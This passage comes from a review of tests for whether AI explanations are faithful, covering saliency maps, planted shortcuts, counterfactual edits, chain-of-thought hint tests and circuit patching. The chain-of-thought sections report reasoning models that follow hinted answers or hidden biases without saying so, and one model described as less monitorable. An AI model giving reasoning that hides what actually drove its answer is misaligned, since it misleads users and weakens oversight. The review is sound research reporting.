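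Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. This method calculates a gradient but discards negative values as it works backwards through the layers. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backprop's, also failed.

The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Such a map of a bird is convincing because it outlines the bird, but it would also outline the bird if the network had learned nothing.

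A small network shows how outlines can appear in a gradient map without any learning. Each unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) from two neighbouring pixels, and the output is the sum of the units. If a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, every unit is active except the one that straddles the jump, where 2 × 1 − 5 is negative. Away from the jump and the ends of the row, each pixel has a gradient of 1, because it contributes 2 through one unit and −1 through another. The two pixels beside the jump have gradients of −1 and 2. The gradient map therefore marks the edge, even though the weights are arbitrary.

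With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling, but scrambling the top layers alone destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values. Many heat maps show only the size of each value, so a user would see the same bird and miss the change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the diagnoses were assigned at random, it couldn't be explaining the link between scan and diagnosis. The maps from Gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they had when the weights were scrambled. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so they would have looked plausible.

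### Disputes over the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. Similar maps for a trained and an untrained network could then both be correct.

They designed tasks on which the maps ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Guided Backprop highlighted whichever object the network had learned to identify. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

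Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, however, a user still couldn't tell a working network's map from a scrambled network's.

The way researchers score the test also matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that it rewards noise. A common measure of how alike two maps look is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. One of its factors is

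(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where A and B are the maps before and after scrambling, σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure static have a covariance of about zero, so the fraction is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would pass. Gradient maps are noisy, so noise may account for part of their good result.

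Binder and colleagues also object to scrambling layers from the output downwards, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers ignore the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. In networks with connections that skip layers, the outputs may also hardly change, so some similarity between the maps is correct.

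In their own removal test, which replaced patches with blurred ones, Guided Backprop clearly outperformed gradients and Integrated Gradients, though it had ranked below both in the scrambling test. The removal test isn't conclusive either, because of how networks react to unfamiliar inputs.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains a little of the original ranking. Their other version scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

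(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.6, the score is 0.2. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random maps, even when the network was fully random. This version assumes that a broken network should produce a disordered map. That is plausible but not certain, since the small network above marks edges even with arbitrary weights.

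*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original test on HiT, an interpretable image transformer, and reports that the maps change strongly. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result doesn't support that, because maps of random noise would change just as strongly.

### Asking about a different label

A heat map should usually change with the label it explains, but Rudin shows nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". She adds that papers tend to show a map only for the correct label, which hides the problem. If a method mostly traces edges, its map for the correct label can look sensible even when the network is always wrong.

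Her figure is one illustration, not a measured test, and identical maps aren't always a mistake. A network choosing between a husky and a malamute may rely on the dog's face for both labels. With only two labels, some faithful maps have to be identical. The two probabilities add up to 1, so if brightening a pixel raises the probability of "cancer" by 0.02, it lowers the probability of "no cancer" by 0.02. A map that shows the size of each effect but not its sign is therefore the same for both labels.

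A fairer test uses inputs in which each label has its own evidence. Wang and colleagues did this for text by joining passages from different classes. For images, a tester could join a photograph of an espresso to one of a baboon and show the result to a network that recognises both. The map for "espresso" should highlight the cup, and the map for "baboon" should highlight the animal. However, a network trained on images of single objects may respond oddly to two, so a failure could be partly due to the unusual input.

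### Planting words in text

Some film reviews include a rating, such as "3 out of 10". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) report in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that earlier studies found BERT classifiers trained on such reviews learn to use the rating and largely ignore everything else. A developer would want an explanation to reveal such a shortcut. To find out which explanation methods could, Bastings and colleagues planted their own shortcuts in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

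The simplest version inserted the made-up word "#0" or "#1" into randomly chosen texts and set each label to match. In the "word in context" version, the made-up word determined the label only if another special word was also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both made-up words appeared, and whichever came first determined the label. Adding these texts made the training data 20% larger.

They then checked that the networks relied on the shortcut. Networks trained on the modified data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of the test texts containing planted words, while those trained on the original data got 50%. The ordinary words in these texts gave no clue to the label, so the networks trained on the modified data must have used the planted ones.

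The study tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. The next table shows the percentage of planted words that each method found in short film-review sentences. A planted word counts as found if the method ranked it first, or in the top two when two words were planted. The results for Integrated Gradients and LIME depend on several settings, and the table uses some of the better ones.

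| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| Gradient, average | 41 | 44 | 42 | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Gradient × input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 58 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |

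When two words are planted, the method that works best for BERT finds only about half of them when applied to the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input works well for the LSTM but badly for BERT. LIME is slower but does fairly well on both networks.

Small choices in how a method is applied matter as much as the method itself. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers that researchers must turn into a single score. If the list is (3, −3), its length is 4.2 but its average is 0. For BERT, switching from length to average lowers the share of one-word shortcuts found from 99% to 41%. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the average, found planted words only 12–13% of the time. Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. For BERT, it found 29% of one-word shortcuts with a baseline of zeros and 71% with a baseline of masks.

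A planted word decides the label by itself, so a method can find it without identifying which label it supports, but in an ordinary review it matters whether a word counts for or against the label. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masking test, in which signed leave-one-out far outscored the plain gradient on the same film-review sentences.

The main objection to the design is that the planted words are too easy to find, because they never occur in the original texts and always predict the label. A rating such as "7 out of 10" uses common words and usually agrees with the rest of the review, so a network may use both the rating and the other text. A developer who sees "#0" and "#1" correctly highlighted also still wouldn't know that their order matters. Each result comes from a single trained network, and Bastings and colleagues warn that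 networks of other types or sizes may give different results. It is therefore unclear how well these methods would work on today's much larger language models.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also uses attribution to detect shortcuts in text. It compares Integrated Gradients and LIME with a new method that looks for attention components affected by the shortcut and traces their output back to individual words. The method was inspired by observations of how planted shortcuts affect those components, so it may have an advantage on shortcuts of that kind.

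### Planting marks in images

The most serious problem for a hospital may be a model that relies on a shortcut the hospital doesn't suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. They deliberately built similar cases using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital's "MGH" tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

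To confirm that a network relied on a mark, the researchers added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the mark if adding it switched the prediction to the class associated with the mark more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as normal if every mark did so less than 10% of the time.

When the tester knew about the mark, heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but worked less well for the blur. The tester had to use images that contained the mark and request heat maps for the label it went with. But a tester who already suspects the tag can measure the network's reliance on it directly by editing X-rays, so the heat map adds little.

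When the tester didn't know about the mark and had only ordinary images, none of the methods reliably distinguished the networks that relied on it from the normal ones. Heat maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. This may be the edge problem again, because a printed tag has sharp edges.

The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about a possible shortcut. Among those who had been warned, only a method that measures a model's reliance on named concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark.

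Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people notice. They also criticise the measure Adebayo and colleagues used for unknown shortcuts, the similarity between heat maps from a normal network and from one with a shortcut. The similarity was 0.991 for an invented heat map that always marks the right region and 0.996 for one made of noise, so the measure barely separates a perfect explanation from a useless one.

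Their alternative trains a second network to predict whether an explanation came from a model with a shortcut. For each type of mark, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. With heat maps as the explanations, it was right 80% of the time when the mark was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures of the class associated with the square, it was right 84% of the time even when the square was absent.

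This shows that heat maps can contain traces of a shortcut that people miss. The result doesn't give the hospital a way to find an unknown shortcut, because the second network learned from explanations labeled with the correct answer for the same shortcut. To produce those labeled examples, the hospital would already need to know what to look for.

Conventional heat maps may also be the wrong kind of explanation for this purpose. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution misses. In the tag example, such a method could lead a developer to the tagged training X-rays even if the patient's own X-ray had no tag.

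### Objects with removable parts

Planted marks test whether a method finds one decisive feature. Artificial pictures allow a finer test because their makers control every part. In FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark of artificial birds, researchers can remove a part, such as the beak, without leaving a hole in the picture.

Suppose removing the beak lowers the score for a species by 4 points, removing the wings lowers it by 1, and removing the tail doesn't change it. A faithful explanation should rank the beak first and assign the tail no importance. Because the background behind the missing beak is intact, the drop is less likely to be caused by an artifact such as a black patch. A bird without a beak is still unlike the training images, though, unless they included incomplete birds.

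Removing parts cleanly doesn't solve the problem of overlapping evidence, as in the review that was both "dreadful" and "boring". The tester knows every part of the picture but still has to decide what importance means when parts can replace each other. An explanation method that works on artificial birds may also fail on photographs.

### Newer image networks

Many of these tests began with convolutional networks, but transformers now dominate computer vision. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) says that FunnyBirds covers convolutional networks and the original type of image transformer, but not later designs. The paper's benchmark runs 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several of those later designs. It uses real photographs, so nobody knows in advance what the networks rely on, but it shows whether a method's ranking stays the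 same when the network changes.

Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, were the best at placing their highest values on the labelled object in convolutional networks and most transformers, but they did poorly on transformers with a form of attention that needs less computation. Part of their success came from a lenient measure, which counts any point inside a box drawn around the object as correct. If the box covers 70% of the photograph, a random point succeeds 70% of the time. The maps were much less accurate when scored against precise outlines of the objects.

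Grad-CAM, which passed the original scrambling test, was also unstable on transformers whose attention covers the whole image, so slight changes to the image could alter its maps. Attention Rollout was stable, but its maps were poorly localized, and it works on only one of the seven transformer variants in the benchmark.

Only one of the eight networks was convolutional and the other seven were transformer variants, which is too few convolutional networks to support strong claims about how rankings differ between the two families. An explanation that matches the labelled object may also be unfaithful, since a network may recognise wolves by the snow around them. Still, Bastings and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between BERT and the LSTM, where they had confirmed what the networks used. An explanation method's good result on one type of network is therefore weak evidence that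 it will work on another.

### How much a pass or a failure counts

Failing a test can be more informative than passing it. Suppose half of the available methods would be faithful on a hospital's real network. In a test with a planted tag, 95% of the faithful methods find the tag, but so do 60% of the others, because the tag is easy to find. Passing then raises the hospital's confidence that a method is faithful from 50% to 61% (0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30)), while failing lowers it to 11% (0.025 / (0.025 + 0.20)).

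A failed test is the strongest evidence against a method when the tester has confirmed what the network uses, as in the planted-word tests. If a method can't find the one word that decides the label, there is little reason to trust it on a harder case. Failing the scrambling test is weaker evidence, because a faithful map can stay similar after scrambling if the lower layers are intact or the picture contains only one object. Even a clear failure applies only to the settings tested, since BERT's gradients fail or succeed depending on how the tester turns them into a score.

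A method's success on one test carries over less well to others, even when both tests use planted shortcuts. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every one-word shortcut in the LSTM. When the shortcut depended on a second word, the same method found 76% of the planted words in short sentences and 35% in long reviews. No planted tag resembles the mix of signals in a network that scores cancer risk, which may combine tissue density, faint differences in texture and traces of the scanner, several of which carry the same information.

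The hospital can make the test more relevant by using the same type of network it plans to deploy and planting the sort of shortcut it fears, such as a scanner label that agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. But planting a shortcut changes what the network learns, so the hospital would still be testing the explanation method on a specially trained copy. It also can't plant a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

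## Testing explanations of language models by intervention

A hospital that uses a language model to read referral letters can change one thing in a letter, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this an *intervention*. It doesn't require retraining the model with planted shortcuts, which a hospital usually can't do. Interventions can test explanations other than heat maps, such as a concept ("the letter describes severe pain"), the reasoning the model writes out before its answer, or a claim about which of the model's internal parts produced the output. Each of these implies that some particular change would alter the output, so a tester can make that change and check.

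### The effect of a concept

Suppose someone claims that a model gives a restaurant review more stars because the review praises the food. Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it is a poor test, because restaurants with good food often have good service too. Suppose praise for the food adds one star to the model's rating and praise for the service adds another. If 80% of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 30% of those that criticise the food, the average ratings of the two groups will differ by 1.5 stars, which overstates the effect of praising the food by half.

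A better test compares two versions of one review that differ only in what they say about the food. If x is the original, x′ is the edited version and f is the model's output, the effect for that review is

f(x′) − f(x)

The average over many pairs is the concept's effect on the model. The edited version is called a *counterfactual* because it stands for the review the customer would have written if the food had been different.

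Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to write such edits for *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and ended up with 15,089 texts. A worker might get a review that praises the lobster but complains about a rude waiter, and be asked to make the service good without changing what it says about the food, ambiance or noise. Five workers then labelled each text, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

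The pairs reveal something about a model before anyone applies an explanation method. This table shows how many stars each change from negative to positive added on average, in people's ratings and in those of a BERT model trained on the reviews:

| Concept | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. The columns do align well for food and noise, but BERT reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do.

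Explanation methods have to estimate these effects without seeing the edited review. One method, INLP, removes a concept from the model's internal numbers by deleting the directions that linear probes use to detect it. The study also included a very simple baseline, which finds another real review with the combination of concepts that the edited review would have and compares the model's ratings of the two. This baseline did best overall, and only two of the other methods ranked first on any measure of error. Its advantage was that it used predicted labels for all four concepts and information about which one would change, while some of the other methods had neither. Even so, a method that examines a model's internals should be able to beat a search for a similar review.

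### Edits written by language models

Paying people to edit thousands of texts is expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues had ChatGPT write the edits and told it to change one concept while holding related ones fixed. They measured error as the gap between the effect estimated from each generated edit and the effect found with the human edit. The average error was 0.32, or 0.30 if the prompt included examples. It was 0.52 for the best method that searched for similar reviews and 0.66 for picking a review at random.

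Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard called *order-faithfulness*. If an explanation ranks food above noise, changing the food must have the larger effect on the model's output. The standard ignores the size of the scores, so it suits explanations whose scores have no natural unit. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on counterfactuals always meet the standard if the counterfactuals are right on average, which a language model's edits may not be. They also show that any method that uses only the observed data can rank two concepts wrongly after a small change to how the data arise, such as the addition of a hidden common cause.

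A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reverses the ranking of the two approaches. It replaces human edits with explicit rules for generating each text. For job applications, the rules specify how gender and other traits affect education and work experience. A program draws a value for every trait, and GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement, using a set template and an invented persona. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one value and recalculates everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same template and persona. Two other datasets cover diagnosing diseases from forum posts and predicting violence against nurses from interviews.

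Across five models and three datasets, edits written by language models put the effects of two changes in the right order only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best method of searching for similar texts was right 74% of the time. Toker and colleagues suggest that the edits did well on CEBaB because language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews.

The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's workers changed one concept and held everything else constant, so their pairs measure that concept's *direct effect*. In LIBERTy's main results, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience, so the pairs measure its *total effect*. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats equally qualified men and women differently needs the direct effect, which a method could estimate poorly even if it scores well on LIBERTy.

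The best method's lead also depends on which model it is explaining. The method finds similar texts with a small network trained on the same task. It gets the order right 88% of the time for DeBERTa, another small network trained on that task, and 70% of the time for GPT-4o, which had no such training. Two of the simpler methods get it right 67% and 68% of the time for GPT-4o.

Toker and colleagues report that commercial language models react less to traits such as race and gender, probably because developers trained them to. GPT-4o reacted weakly to gender in job applications, but in the nursing interviews it reacted to race more strongly than any of the other four models, and more strongly than the dataset's rules justified. So if a model is insensitive to gender in another organization's CVs, a hospital can't assume that it is insensitive to race in the hospital's own letters.

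Several recent papers check generated edits before using them. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a language model relabels the concepts in each edited text to confirm that the intended one changed and to count unintended changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows two judge models the original and edited texts in random order, without telling them which is which. It keeps an edit only if both judges find that the right attribute changed, the attribute meant to stay fixed did not, and the text still reads well. Language-model judges may overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the edit, so the paper also checks their verdicts against human labels and deliberate errors.

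*RATE* (2024) corrects for flaws in the rewritten texts instead of filtering them out. It studies reward models, which score the quality of a text. Suppose making an answer more cheerful raises its score by 1.0, but the rewriting model also tidies the grammar, which adds another 0.3. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives 1.3. RATE then has the model rewrite the cheerful version to remove the cheerfulness. Both rewritten versions now have tidy grammar, so comparing them gives 1.0. The correction works to the extent that both rewrites introduce the same unintended changes.

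### Comparing an edit with a harmless rewording

Even a perfect edit changes the wording as well as the concept, and wording also affects a language model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 questions from a medical exam, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which is well within chance, so the 14.9% is not strong evidence that the patient's gender affects the model's answers.

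They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. The paraphrase serves as a baseline, as random deletion does for heat maps. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study that had reported that medical models were sensitive to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six significant results.

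Some effects remain with the control. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias on a task of inferring people's occupations from short biographies. They also found that counting changed answers is an insensitive measure. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, the answer stays the same. Comparing the probabilities detects much smaller effects, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

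The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose that swapping "man" for "woman" changes 15 of 100 triage decisions. If 8 become more urgent and 7 less urgent, the model is unstable but shows no clear preference. If 13 become less urgent and 2 more urgent, the model is probably giving women lower priority. A paraphrase control that only counts changed decisions could miss this, because 15 random changes give the same count as 15 one-sided ones.

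With these controls, a hospital can estimate how much changing a particular fact shifts a deployed black-box model's output on letters like its own, beyond the effect of rewording. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. The result doesn't explain how the model gets from the fact to the output, and it doesn't cover facts that nobody tested.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer. If a model writes that a patient needs urgent care because of chest pain and a family history of heart disease, a doctor can judge whether those are good reasons, but can't tell from the text alone whether they led to the model's answer.

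In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that adds a biasing hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. They found that models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and gave other, plausible-sounding reasons instead.

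Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2023, changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model probably isn't relying on the reasoning. A model can pass this test and still fail Turpin's, because the hint might push the reasoning towards A, and the reasoning might then determine the answer without mentioning the hint.

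Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. Even with this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each mentioned the hint less than half the time when it had changed their answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for a more recent set of reasoning models, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a mention. The rate was 69.7% when a Claude model judged the reasoning and 82.6% when a keyword search combined with a locally run model did. For hints that gave the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. This may be because a keyword search would count reasoning that repeats the user's opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. Both methods ranked the models in about the same order, so the test seems better suited to comparing models than to estimating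 how often any one of them omits its reasons. The paper also warns against comparing its figures directly with Anthropic's, because the questions, hints and judges differed.

The hint test also needs a control for rewording. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions after a hint is added, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 140 of them (70%). If adding a neutral sentence instead would have caused the same switch on 20 of those questions, then some of the 60 apparent omissions may be cases where the hint's content didn't affect the answer and the reasoning was right to leave it out.

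OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that its written reasoning was a less reliable guide for people checking its behaviour.

A hospital could run the hint test on referral letters, which often include the referring doctor's guess at a diagnosis. It could change the guess, keep the symptoms the same, and check whether the model's diagnosis follows the guess and whether its reasoning mentions it. One clear, repeatable case where the guess changes the diagnosis but the reasoning omits it is enough to show that the reasoning isn't a complete explanation. Finding no such case is weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because the test covers only the kinds of hint the hospital tried.

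### Stated reasons and actual effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, extend the test from inserted hints to everything in the question. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man and a woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time and explained its choices by age, skills and personality. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

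To do this systematically, they have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and, for each concept, write a version of the question with that concept changed or removed. They collect 50 answers to each version. A concept's effect is how much the distribution of answers changes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical. Its stated importance is the share of explanations that imply it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and stated importance across the concepts in a question, so it is high when the model's explanations mostly mention the concepts that change its answers.

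One medical question described a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor reading the explanations would have been misled about which facts most affected the answers. Yang and colleagues' objection also applies here, because removing any sentence could shift the answers a little. But removing her mental state had more than three times the effect of removing either of the other facts the paper lists, so rewording alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

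The overall scores are much less certain. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, but the test used only 30 questions. Claude's score could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.59 and GPT-3.5's between 0.18 and 0.77, so the results don't establish a ranking. Scores for single questions are even less reliable. On one question about social stereotypes, all three concepts had the same tiny effect on Claude's answers, to two decimal places. A correlation means very little in that case, but Claude still got a score of 0.45 because the statistical method also uses information from the other questions.

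Matton and colleagues' examples of what the explanations leave out are more useful than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which one was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this was impossible to determine, and explained that the question was ambiguous. Without the mention of the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both models frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their training to avoid stereotypes. That may be sensible behavior, but the explanations were unfaithful because they didn't mention it.

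### Searching for unmentioned reasons

Tests of this kind depend on someone thinking of the right concept, and nobody would think to check for some biases. For example, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a hiring system that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests concepts that might affect decisions. It then writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes it. The tested model decides on both. If it approves one version and rejects the other, another language model checks whether the tested model cited the concept as a justification in its reasoning. The method reports a concept if the changed decisions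 lean clearly in one direction and the tested model cited the concept in at most 30% of them.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when they included a sentence identifying the applicant as a member of a minority religion. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's reasoning treated the debts as a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other. The search also showed that QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, a bias that earlier manual studies had not tested for.

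The test compares changes in each direction, so random reactions to wording should mostly cancel out. The comparison wouldn't remove a consistent side effect, such as a preference for longer applications when the edit adds a sentence, although a language model screens the edits for such problems. The weaker findings also need replication, since a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is surprising because those effects had passed a strict significance test.

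This kind of search gives a hospital a practical way to look for problems before relying on a model's stated reasons. It needs only the model's answers and reasoning, so it works on a commercial model. But finding nothing doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. The search covers only concepts that a language model would suggest after reading 30 letters, which might not include an equivalent of floor-buffing.

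### Patching internal parts

Researchers who have a model's weights can also change its internal numbers, called *activations*. They use one such method, *activation patching*, to test whether the model uses the information that a linear probe detects, which the probe alone can't show.

The researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the second prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved value from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and later parts of the model use that information.

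The usual measure is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose this is 4 for the first prompt, −2 for the second, and 2.5 for the second prompt after patching. The patch has restored

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

or 75% of the difference. This doesn't mean that the component does 75% of the work. Several components may carry the same information, as two words in a review can, in which case patching any one of them could restore most of the difference, while removing one might change little. Patching can also put the model into a mixed state that no real text would produce.

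### Scoring a circuit

To test a proposed circuit, the small part of a network that is supposed to carry out a task, researchers leave it alone and replace the activations of everything outside it, either with averages over many prompts or with values from a different prompt. A common score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the whole model scores 4.0, the circuit alone scores 3.3 and the fully replaced model scores 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. The other 20% of the behaviour remains unexplained.

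*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences that mention two people, repeat one name, and should end with the other. It identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that carry out attention, which is now one of the best-known circuits. The circuit achieved 87% of the whole model's performance, so 13% was unexplained even for a narrow task in a very small model.

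An average score can hide large errors. If a circuit reproduces 150% of the effect on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, its average is a perfect 100%, although it is wrong on every prompt. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score can also change substantially depending on how the researcher replaces the rest of the model. Image researchers have the same problem when they choose whether to fill deleted pixels with black or a blur.

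Attention heads and single units are also hard to interpret, because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, builds circuits from *features* instead. A separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, approximates a layer's activations h as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large collection:

h = b + Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + ε

Here dᵢ is a pattern, aᵢ is how active it is, b is a constant and ε is what the patterns don't capture. People then name each feature by reading texts that activate it. The error term ε resembles the residual in Steerling-8B's concept layer. If a circuit includes ε, part of the behaviour depends on numbers that nobody has named, but leaving it out may make the circuit less faithful.

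Marks and colleagues also used their features to change a classifier that inferred people's professions from biographies but relied partly on gender. They had a person pick out the features that seemed irrelevant to profession and switched them off. The classifier then relied less on gender. This is better evidence than a plausible name alone, because the names led to a correct prediction about the classifier's behaviour.

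The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods of this kind on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. The best methods for this either estimated the effects of patching from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The other part tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition problem. A method trained to find that variable did best. Features from sparse autoencoders may be easier to read than the model's raw units, but they were no better for locating the variable.

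More remains unexplained in larger models. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the published cases are a selection of successes.

A faithful circuit supports only the claim that certain parts of a model are enough to produce a stated share of one behaviour on one kind of prompt. That is far from explaining why a model marked a particular 300-word referral letter as non-urgent. Patching may still help with a specific worry, such as whether a patient's sex affects the urgency score. A hospital with an open model could find the activations that encode sex, replace them with values from an otherwise identical letter about the opposite sex, and measure whether the score changes. If the hospital can reach its model only through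 a supplier's interface, it will have to edit the letters instead.

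## Studies with users and in medical practice

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. It helps a doctor only if it leads to better decisions, such as overruling the model when it is wrong and following it when it is right. Researchers can measure this by showing people a model's outputs with explanations and counting their mistakes.

### Catching a bird classifier's mistakes

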